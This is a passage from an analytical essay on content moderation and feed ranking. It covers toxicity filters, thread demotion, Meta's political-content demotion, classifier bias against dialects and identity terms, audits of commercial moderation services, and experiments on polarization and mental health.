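Rewriting helped least at the highest thresholds, where many tweets contained only insults. It also helped less on topics where toxic language was common and closely tied to the subject's usual vocabulary. Asking people to write more calmly about these topics preserves less of what they meant.

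The rewritten tweets didn't always keep the message. One tweet cursed the 60 million Americans who had voted for "racist hateful bullshit". The polite version kept the accusation of racism and replaced the curse with a statement of strong disagreement. But the model turned an antisemitic outburst addressed to the Auschwitz museum into a remark about having strong feelings on the topic, which hides the writer's view. The average similarity between originals and rewrites was 0.97 out of 1, but pairs of tweets in general average about 0.7 on this scale.

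Both tests simulate removing tweets, but a demoted tweet stays on the site, where some people would still see it. Twitter had already moderated these tweets, so the tests measure the effect of an extra filter on top of the existing rules. The most recent tweets are from early 2022, and the accounts come from a sample that other researchers collected in 2015.

The simulation also leaves out how people would react to the filter. On a real site, some authors would probably write more politely to get past it, and people who had kept quiet for fear of abuse might start to post. Both reactions could restore some of the lost variety. The distance measure counts every loss equally, whether the deleted tweet was a racist slur or a furious account of a beating by the police, and it doesn't show whether a calmer tweet made the same point.

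### When one comment sinks a thread

Differences between topics in how often comments are flagged grow if a site demotes whole threads. Suppose a filter flags 2% of comments about gardening and 10% of comments about immigration, each independently of the others, and every thread has 20 comments. If one flagged comment is enough to demote a thread, a thread avoids demotion only if all 20 comments pass. The probability of that is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, for a gardening thread and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, for an immigration thread. The site therefore demotes 33% of the gardening threads and 88% of the immigration threads.

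Most people who lose readers wrote comments that pass the filter. Nine in ten comments about immigration pass, but 86% of those are in threads that the site demotes because of other people's comments.

The operator could require more flagged comments before demoting a thread.

| Flagged comments needed to demote a 20-comment thread | Gardening threads demoted | Immigration threads demoted |
|---|---|---|
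| 1 | 33% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 32% |

The second rule demotes far fewer threads on both subjects, but it makes an immigration thread about 45 times as likely to be demoted as a gardening thread, compared with less than three times under the first rule. A more lenient rule therefore reduces the total loss of visibility but concentrates the remaining loss on the contested topic.

Real comments are not independent, because one insult tends to provoke another. If the flagged comments cluster in a few threads, more threads have none, and the first rule demotes fewer than 88%. Hacker News's penalty on stories with more comments than votes also applies to whole threads.

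### Meta turns down politics

Meta tried demoting political content directly. In February 2021, it announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, updated until 2025) that Facebook would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, exempting posts from official government agencies. Mark Zuckerberg had said that users didn't want politics to take over their feeds, though by Facebook's own count, politics made up only about 3% of what Americans saw.

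That August, Facebook changed how it ranked political posts for some users. It gave less weight to the chance that a reader would comment on or share a post, and more to the chance of negative feedback. A predicted comment then counted less on a post about an election than on one about a football match. In July 2022, Facebook reduced the weight of comments and shares for political content worldwide.

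Meanwhile the company had been testing a much harsher approach, which The Wall Street Journal described in January 2023 from internal documents (Election Law Blog quotes the report at length). In late 2021, tired of accusations of political bias, Zuckerberg and Meta's board chose the most drastic of several options and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible.

Views of news publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell, and users didn't like the result. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*, CNN, Fox News and similar outlets lost 40% to 60% of their views. The Examiner writes that Zuckerberg ended the test, which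 covered the United States and Canada, by the end of June 2022. It also writes that less trusted outlets gained views, but the Journal reported only that they lost less.

A Meta spokeswoman told the Journal that people wanted less politics overall while still being able to engage with it, and that the company's changes had achieved this (The Washington Times, 2023). The company's surveys support her to some extent, since people who got the milder version said they saw less content that they didn't find valuable.

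Meta went further on its other platforms. In February 2024, as Brown (2026) notes in *Democracy Needs Reach*, Instagram announced that it would not proactively recommend political content on Instagram or Threads. People could still see politics from accounts they followed, so the rule had little effect on famous accounts, but a newcomer with a dozen followers lost the main way of reaching anyone else. Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, thinks platforms should instead guarantee every verified account a minimum number of recommendations for a few political posts a week. He argues that equal votes are not enough for political equality if some citizens have no real chance to be heard. Many users would object that they use Instagram to get away from politics.

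In January 2025, Meta reversed its policy on political posts. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, the company now treats them more like other posts and may recommend them from accounts that people don't follow, though users can still ask to see less. Facebook's default changed accordingly. In September 2024, users had to change a setting to see more politics, and by May 2025 they had to change it to see less.

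### How much news disappeared

In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) counted reactions, such as likes, to 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organizations. They used a statistical method to find the dates when the numbers changed, then compared these dates with Meta's announcements.

| Period | Average reactions per news post | What was happening |
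|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 | Pandemic, presidential election, first small tests |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Wider tests |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | Worldwide change in July |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | Further changes in April 2023 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 | Demotion continues |
| April to December 2024 | 633 | Presidential election |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 | Demotion ends in January |

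Reactions fell by 78% from the first period to the lowest, but the first period was unusually busy. Compared with the average of 1,551 in the two years before, the fall was about two thirds.

Publishers posted about as often as before, and traffic to a group of their websites held fairly steady. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's, rose over the same years. This makes it hard to blame a general loss of interest in Facebook or in news. The drop in spring 2022 began a little before Meta announced wider tests on 24 May, so the announced changes alone don't easily explain it. A harsher test in the United States during those months, reported by the Journal, could explain the timing.

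Reactions are only a proxy for views, and not all news is political, since CNN also posts about hurricanes and film stars. The study therefore shows what happened to news organizations, but not how much political talk between ordinary users disappeared.

Talaga and colleagues found that the demotion hit low-quality outlets hardest, which seems to contradict the Journal's report that trusted publishers lost more. Both may be right, because the Journal described views during one test, while Talaga and colleagues measured reactions over several years, using outside ratings of quality. Low-quality outlets also had more reactions to lose. After the reversal in January 2025, only low- and medium-quality outlets recovered. The data end in February 2025, a few weeks into the new Trump presidency, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the ranking change from that of the political events.

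Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied the posts that could appear in users' feeds. They asked 1,115 Americans to share the lists of pages and groups they followed, then collected 193 million posts from a sample of these sources. About 18% of the posts were political, and the 2021 change reduced the number of political posts by only 0.4% to 0.6%. This fits the finding that publishers kept posting even though the feed showed their posts to fewer people.

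Followed pages and groups supplied 30% to 40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022. If Facebook had shown their political posts in proportion to their share of all posts, these alone would have made up roughly 5% to 7% of everything people saw. In April 2023, Meta put the share of politics from all sources at under 3%. The gap is consistent with demotion, but Meta may define politics more narrowly than the researchers do, so this is weak evidence.

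### Subject rules and tone rules

Demoting political content differs from ranking for civility, though Meta did it partly for the same reason, to calm its users. People can get past a tone filter by writing more calmly, and most of the rewritten tweets would pass one. They can get past a rule about subject only by dropping the subject. Such a rule demotes a courteous explanation of a tax bill along with the abuse around it, so there may be no visible calm post that makes the same point as the angry ones.

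Under a subject rule, the operator doesn't have to decide which side is ruder, and people who write polished prose gain no advantage over people who swear. But someone still has to define politics and decide whether a post about a school's toilets or a footballer's religion counts as political.

Facebook's August 2021 version combined the two kinds of rule. It applied only to political posts, and among them it favoured those that readers were unlikely to argue about or reject. An outsider who saw only that political posts had lost readers couldn't tell how much each rule contributed.

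### Social issues on Hacker News

Hacker News has faced the same question about its ranking system, which has no announced rule on politics. In October 2014, the Linux developer Matthew Garrett published an analysis of hourly data on each story's age, votes and position, covering just over two months. He found that stories with words such as "women" and "female" in their titles often carried a penalty, and concluded that the site tended to penalize social issues. He admitted that this conclusion agreed with his "innate prejudice".

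In the discussion that edwintorok started on Hacker News, one commenter complained that Garrett had chosen his keywords selectively. The commenter added some that he had left out.

| Keyword | Stories with a penalty | Stories without |
|---|---|---|
| women | 13 | 4 |
| female | 5 | 1 |
| woman | 2 | 7 |
| girls | 0 | 3 |
| equal (and related words) | 2 | 3 |

If no story appears twice, 22 of the 40 stories, or 55%, carried a penalty. A year earlier, Shirriff had estimated that 20% of front-page stories of all kinds and 38% of second-page stories were penalized. The 55% looks high by comparison, but the sample is small, and Garrett and Shirriff may not have identified penalties in the same way. The keywords are also crude, since two of the five penalized "female" stories were about animals.

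The moderator said the code takes no account of social issues, but he agreed with Garrett that heated social and political stories attract many votes and many flags, and that the flags push them down. He said the same happens to stories about high-frequency trading or rival styles of programming language, because the community is divided on those too. Garrett answered that a system is biased against social issues if they set off its penalties more often than other stories do, even if it also penalizes other subjects.

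The moderator also defended the result, arguing that angry threads drive away thoughtful users and attract people who enjoy a fight, in a cycle that continues until the site is "scorched earth". One commenter suggested turning off comments on sensitive stories so that people could at least read them. Another replied that readers could then not challenge whichever version of a story reached the front page.

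Garrett and the moderator disagreed partly about whether "algorithm" includes the users who flag stories, a question evidence can't settle. They also disagreed about why stories on social issues lose rank. If heat is the reason, a story about sexism should lose no more rank than one about programming languages with the same age, votes and number of comments. If it loses more, something about the subject is attracting flags. Outsiders could test this with a few thousand stories if they chose the subjects before looking at the ranks.

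The timing of the flags would be even better evidence. The moderator said that users flag threads that turn into flamewars. But one user in the discussion, who shared many of Garrett's views, reported flagging diversity stories that seemed likely to invite a fight, and another made a point of flagging "pointless social war mongering posts". Flags like these can arrive before the comments turn hostile. Hacker News could check how often that happened, but outsiders can't see the flags.

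## Whose posts are demoted

A site that applies the same threshold to everyone can still hide some people's harmless posts more often than others'. Suppose three groups of users each write 10,000 posts. Abusive posts make up 3% of the total in groups A and B and 6% in group C. The site's filter catches 80% of the abusive posts from each group. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts from groups A and C but 4% of those from group B, perhaps because B's members write in a dialect that the software misclassifies.

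| Group | Abusive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | All flagged posts | Share of flagged posts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 of 300 | 194 of 9,700 | 434 | 55% |
| B | 240 of 300 | 388 of 9,700 | 628 | 38% |
| C | 480 of 600 | 188 of 9,400 | 668 | 72% |

Someone in group B who writes 500 harmless posts a year can expect the filter to flag about 20 of them, twice as many as for someone in group A. Groups B and C have nearly the same number of flagged posts, B because the filter makes more mistakes about its members and C because its members break the rules more often. An outsider who knows only the totals can't tell these two causes apart.

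### Identity words and dialect

Because classifiers learn from comments that people have rated, a word that often appears in abuse can raise the score of a harmless comment. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, where early versions of Jigsaw's model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the Wikipedia discussions that Jigsaw used for training, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

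The team added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages, chosen because they contained the affected words. By one measure, this reduced the differences in false-positive rates between 51 identity terms by 29%, and it hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) gave the example of other classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

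Dialect causes similar errors. African American English is a variety of English common among Black Americans, with its own grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two large collections of rated tweets. The first classifier labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the English more typical of white users. The second labelled 26% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% in white-aligned English. Among tweets that raters had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the second classifier let through 30.5% of those in white-aligned English and 4.2% of those in African American English.

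These figures depend on the raters' labels being correct, but the raters may have misread the dialect too. To test this, Sap and colleagues asked people to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect each tweet was probably in. Raters who weren't told the dialect judged that an African American English tweet could offend somebody in 42.5% of their ratings, compared with 33% for those who were told. This suggests that part of the bias comes from people not knowing how a phrase is normally used, although some raters may only have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

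Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in five Twitter datasets. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to ignore signs of dialect, which substantially reduced false positives with little loss of accuracy. But Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested several tools on YouTube comments, tweets and interview transcripts and found that most were still biased against African American English.

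Testimony can score highly for the same reason as a quoted insult. In another example from Resende and colleagues, Perspective gave a text containing the sentence "The police murder us" a higher toxicity score than "African-Americans deserve to die respectfully". *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) cites research showing that both software and ordinary users disproportionately flag posts in which people describe their own experiences of racial discrimination.

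Users can enforce a civility rule against such complaints, as happened on Nextdoor. During the 2020 protests over police violence, Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, posted a taunting message to neighbours whose comments about the protests she considered racist. Volunteer moderators flagged it under a rule about being "civil and respectful", and she told BuzzFeed News that the site suspended her for 48 hours. Her message was rude, so the rule arguably applied.

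### What recent audits found

Most of the early studies tested classifiers that researchers had built themselves. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) instead tested five commercial services, sending them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The study used four collections of text, each half hateful and half harmless. The table shows the results for two of them: Civil Comments, which contains fairly long and openly hateful comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which includes many stereotypes and veiled insults.

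| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | Social Bias corpus: harmless texts flagged | Social Bias corpus: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

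All five services missed more hate when it was veiled. On a third collection, mostly machine-written veiled hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75% of the hateful ones. By contrast, when Google's service was given 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

The researchers also replaced the name of a minority group in each sentence with that of the corresponding majority group. The minority version usually scored higher. The gap averaged 0.24 for words such as "gay", enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. Sentences about Latinos, however, often scored slightly lower than the same sentences about white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test, although it missed more than half of the veiled hate in the table.

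Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the mistakes to find their causes. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, and writing in dialect made up 1% to 7%. Neutral statements that mentioned a group were more common. The two researchers thought that up to 13% of a service's supposed false positives were hateful, so the original labels were not fully reliable either.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool on the live video site Twitch that holds back suspect chat messages and shows them to a channel's moderators. In December 2024 and January 2025, they sent more than 107,000 comments from four collections to private streams with AutoMod at its strictest setting. It held back 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones.

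At those rates, if 300 of 10,000 messages in a chat were hateful, AutoMod would hold back about 66 of those and 1,552 harmless messages. Real chats are probably easier to filter than the four collections, because one of them consists of messages written to fool classifiers.

Two smaller tests suggest that AutoMod relied heavily on particular words. The researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and AutoMod then blocked all of them. They also had a language model write harmless educational and empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. Every sentence contained a phrase chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't estimate how often streamers lose harmless messages. Still, the results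 show that a stream about racism or disability could lose much of its discussion while polite bigotry stayed visible.

When given Twitch's guidelines, leading language models did better than AutoMod on the same material, which suggests that newer systems can avoid many of its mistakes.

None of these tests measured rank. A site that demotes posts by such scores would make the same mistakes, but the penalty for each would be milder.

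### Languages that systems read badly

The people who lose harmless posts can also be the ones the software protects least. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that both failures happen because the software judges the words in a message instead of what the message does. It therefore misses threats that contain no flagged words and blocks friendly messages that contain reclaimed slurs. They cite a test in which four classifiers correctly passed only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights."

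They tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, from a simple word list to two recent language models built for moderation. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, which widened the gap between languages. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a software vendor, but the study included no commercial products.

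The study found one system that produced the most false positives and missed the most abuse in the same language. Otherwise, as Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge, most evidence for the two failures comes from different groups of people, with false positives best documented for varieties of English and missed abuse for languages with little training data. Many groups may suffer both, but few studies have measured both for the same people.

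They also warn against publishing only false-positive rates. A system that cannot process Arabic might flag nothing in it, so its false-positive rate for Arabic speakers would be zero, but it would not protect them from abuse. Missed abuse can have terrible consequences. They cite a 2023 report in which Amnesty International said that Meta's systems failed to deal properly with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its ranking amplified those posts.

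At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR reviewed the company's moderation in Israel and the Palestinian territories during the fighting of May 2021, and published its findings in September 2022. Meta had wrongly acted against more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones per user, and had missed more rule-breaking in Hebrew. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It may also have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. BSR found no intention to discriminate, but concluded that the bias had affected Palestinians' ability to speak freely.

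Meta then built a Hebrew classifier. In October 2023, however, The Wall Street Journal reported that after Hamas's attack on Israel the company had cut from 80% to 25% the certainty its software needed before hiding comments from the Palestinian territories. Meta had reason to fear abuse in those weeks, but the change put harmless comments at greater risk of being hidden, and it affected people whose language the software had misjudged two years before.

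### Whose judgements count

The people who label examples, report posts and write the rules for platforms may not resemble the users. Chen and Lee studied how this affects readers. They reused ratings from the 2021 survey of Americans that showed how badly a single threshold fits individual preferences, keeping 16,221 participants and 102,463 comments. Shown the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. Asian participants wanted to remove 39%, Black participants 35% and Hispanic participants 33%, all more than white participants.

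Chen and Lee then simulated moderation by teams of 20 drawn from the participants. One randomly chosen member decided whether each comment stayed. The researchers calculated how much this reduced the toxicity of the remaining comments, as rated by each group. When men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

| Simulated team | Reduction for women | Reduction for men |
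|---|---|---|
| Matches the US population | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Matches Reddit's volunteer moderators | 12.1% | 15.0% |

Even a representative team helped some groups less than others. Black participants got the smallest reduction of any racial group under each of the four realistic teams, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual participants got a smaller reduction than others until they made up more than about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. A team will leave an insult in place if most of its members don't recognize it.

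The participants were not professional moderators, and real platforms also use written rules, software and appeals. The study measures only the benefit to readers, so a team that removed nearly everything would score very well even if it deleted many harmless posts. The dialect experiment gives another reason to choose raters carefully, because people who understood where a tweet came from objected to it less often. More varied raters could therefore make a system stricter about some posts and more lenient about others. Jury learning, which trains a classifier to reflect chosen proportions of different groups, would make the choice of raters explicit, but someone would still have to set the proportions.

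### Rule-breaking or bias

People notice removals more readily than demotions, so surveys mostly ask about removals. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 social media users whether a platform had removed any of their posts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46% said yes, compared with 26% of those who were neither transgender nor non-binary. By political group, 34% of conservatives, 30% of liberals and 25% of moderates said yes. Black participants were more likely than white participants to report account removals (16% and 10%), but the difference in removed posts was not statistically significant.

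The researchers then asked members of these three groups what platforms had removed. Among 70 conservatives, 20% described posts that the researchers judged clearly false, and 10% described hate speech. Among 66 transgender participants, 21% described posts that were removed as adult material although the posts followed the rules. Among 100 Black participants, 11% described posts about racism or racial justice. Quora removed one conservative's post under its civility guidelines for calling somebody an idiot.

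Haimson and colleagues conclude that the posts conservatives lost were mostly harmful, while transgender and Black users often lost posts that broke no rule. In the example above, conservatives would be more like group C and the other two more like group B. But the researchers relied on participants' descriptions and never saw the posts themselves, and they state that they approached the subject from a social justice perspective. A conservative team might have classified some of the posts differently.

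The most disputed claim is that platforms discriminate against conservatives. After Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the claim disinformation because no trustworthy large-scale study supported it. That inference goes too far, since platforms had given outsiders little data to test the claim. A fairer test compares people or posts that break the rules equally often. Haimson and colleagues summarize research on YouTube in which comments were moderated more on right-leaning videos, apparently because of more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. A follow-up study found that comments on left- and right-leaning videos were equally likely to be moderated.

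A weakness of this method is that adjusting for hate speech or misinformation can hide the bias researchers are looking for if they measure these with standards that already favour one side. *Is Twitter biased against conservatives?*, a study of suspensions on Twitter, offers a good answer to this objection. Yang and colleagues selected 9,000 politically active users in October 2020, half of them Democratic and half Republican, and followed them for six months after the election.

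A 2024 study in *Nature* found that Twitter accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality. A politically neutral rule against such links would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters than Biden supporters. The study can't show that Twitter applied a neutral rule, and it covers suspensions under the company's previous owners.

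Researchers can separate a classifier's bias from differences in how groups behave by changing a single word in a sentence. If the classifier scores "My neighbour is gay" as more toxic than "My neighbour is straight", the difference can't come from how gay or straight people behave online. The tests of identity terms in *Lost in Moderation* are therefore stronger evidence of bias than any comparison of how many posts each group loses. There is no simple equivalent for political sides, because swapping "Republican" for "Democrat" tests how software treats posts about a party, while most complaints are about how platforms treat its supporters.

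## How readers and writers respond, in experiments and models

Changing which posts people see can change how they feel and what they write. Researchers have tested this on real feeds, mostly by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that hides or reorders posts.

In their 2025 experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, they hid posts and comments with a toxicity score of 0.2 or more for six weeks. These users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements than the others, so a company that sells advertising has a reason to leave toxic posts up. The posts and comments they wrote were also less toxic, perhaps because people copy the tone around them or because they had fewer insults to answer.

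At such a low threshold, some of the lost time may come from losing ordinary conversation rather than abuse.

### Lowering hostile political posts

Several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election left polarization unchanged, including ones that gave people a newest-first feed or showed them fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on X that targeted hostile posts directly, in which most participants noticed nothing. *Science* published the paper in 2025.

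In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans each took part in one of two parallel ten-day trials. The researchers left participants' feeds unchanged for the first three days. Then a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and a biased reading of disputed facts. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. The researchers moved hostile posts far down participants' feeds in one trial and added more of them in the other.

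On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Both effects are barely distinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. While reading the calmer feed, people also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by nearly 4), but these differences had faded by the final survey.

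This test used a rule closer to one against intolerance than to civility ranking in the strict sense. The rule could have moved down a courteous post that had four of the eight features, but it would have left an insult about a bus timetable in place. A post calmly arguing that the writer's party should refuse to compromise on abortion would already have one of the features.

The treatment also demoted many political posts. Before the change, political posts made up 32% of what participants saw, and a third of them counted as hostile. The treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, so about three in ten political posts practically disappeared. If the rest of the feed stayed the same, the political share fell to about 25%.

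### Five rankings compared

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, researchers changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They assigned each person at random to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order.

The first ranking raised posts that scored well on Jigsaw's constructive attributes, such as reasoning and compassion. The second did the same and lowered hostile posts. The third replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

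| Ranking | Polarization | Reported experiences | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Raise constructive, lower hostile posts | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Posts that contradict stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Posts that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Added news | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

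The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

The polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it. On the warmth scale alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other averaged about 40 points out of 100. It narrowed by about 1.5 points, just short of statistical significance. The researchers note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so 1.5 points would undo two and a half years of growth. However, only about half of the change came from people warming to the other party, and the rest came from people cooling towards their own.

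Raising constructive posts had a significant effect only when the ranking also lowered hostile ones. This is weak evidence that demotion matters, because the two rankings did not differ significantly. Half the weight of the penalty for hostile posts went to toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and the other half to fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that treats people as outsiders. The team left out Perspective's profanity score because it penalized too many constructive posts. The ranking moved posts by an average of 15 places in a list of 50 and deleted none.

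The index of reported experiences is based on questions such as whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on a site or seen something there that was bad for the world. The index worsened slightly overall, mostly because of the added news and the posts that contradict stereotypes. The ranking that lowered hostile posts had no significant effect on it.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, but time on X rose by about a tenth. The ranking that placed hostile posts lower produced the largest rise on X, so a calmer feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

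News knowledge did not change on average. Each survey tested it with five recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false. Knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who did not lean Democratic, but did not change significantly among Democrats. This was one of 24 subgroup comparisons for the survey results, so the drop could be chance, but it would be a serious drawback if it is real.

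Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered the final survey, although people dropped out at similar rates in every group. The extension worked only on computers and changed only the participants' own feeds. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed everybody's feed, because authors would then adapt, which is plausible but untested.

### A calmer feed and mental health

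General well-being did not change under any of the five rankings. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues), published by the University of Warwick in July 2026, reported a more troubling result. The experiment used an extension to hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit with a toxicity score above 0.33. One control group saw everything. For a second, the extension hid about the same share of posts at random, to show whether hiding posts is disruptive in itself.

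The filter cut toxic material from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%. After six weeks, people with the filter scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the controls on symptoms of anxiety and depression. The difference on the clinical questionnaires was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and about 1 point out of 27 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire, about 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points relative to the controls. Hiding material at random had no detectable effect.

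The filter also made people lonelier, by 0.34 standard deviations, a figure based only on the second of two waves of participants. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people learn from toxic posts what their friends and allies are fighting about, and feel cut off without them. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal accounts, and close to zero for political independents and people who mainly used Reddit. Among the toxic political posts in partisans' Facebook feeds, 48% favoured the reader's own party and 11% the other, with the rest unclear. A toxicity filter may therefore hide a reader's angry allies more often than their angry opponents.

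The finding is hard to reconcile with *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, where ranking hostile posts lower did not change the well-being of 1,400 people. Those people could still see the posts if they scrolled far enough, and the questionnaire measured good moods instead of symptoms. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The Warwick analysis also covers only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although dropping out was unrelated to the filter. One experiment of this size can't establish that toxicity filters harm mental health, but it is a reason not to assume that they improve it.

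The researchers propose labeling toxic posts and letting the reader decide whether to open them. They also suggest treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from celebrities and institutions. Bluesky's exemption for accounts the reader follows has a partly similar effect.

### Why polite people might stop writing

Bao and Liu (2025) use a mathematical model in *Spiral of Silence* to argue that removing toxic posts can also discourage polite members of an ideological minority, even when the platform treats both sides alike. The title comes from the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who described how an opinion comes to look universal as its opponents fall silent.

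Suppose 70% of a site's users belong to one camp and 30% to the other. One user in five writes only toxic posts, and these users are split evenly between the camps. Everyone else writes only civil posts. Readers dislike both toxicity and posts from the other camp. A number between 0 and 1 sets how much weight they give to the author's camp compared with the tone.

With a weight of 0.6, a civil post gets a like from 50% of the readers in its author's own camp and a dislike from 25%. In the other camp, 20% like it and 55% dislike it. If a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases, an average reader from the author's camp is worth 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 to the author, and an average reader from the other camp is worth 0.20 − 0.55 = −0.35. Authors in the two camps meet these readers in different proportions:

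- majority author: 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.07
- minority author: 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.35 = −0.17

Posts compete for attention, so each one reaches more people when fewer are visible. If the platform removes toxic posts, every civil post gains readers. The extra readers are mildly pleasant for the majority author and unpleasant for the minority author. In the model, the chance that a civil user posts is (1 + reach × value of an average reader) / 2, where reach is 1 minus the total quantity of visible posts. With these numbers, the model gives the following results.

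| | No toxic posts removed | All toxic posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of a civil post | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Civil majority users who post | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| Civil minority users who post | 45.6% | 44.9% |

In Bao and Liu's model, polite minority users write less after the platform removes toxic posts, although none of their own posts broke a rule. In this example the change is under one percentage point, and most of the gap between the camps existed before the removal. They prove the direction of the effect but do not estimate its size from data.

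Whether each camp writes more or less also depends on how much weight readers give to camps. With the same 70/30 split, both camps write more after the removal if the weight is below about 0.36, and both write less if it is above about 0.83. Between those values, the majority writes more and the minority writes less. Demoting toxic posts also frees attention for other posts, so it should have a similar but weaker effect.

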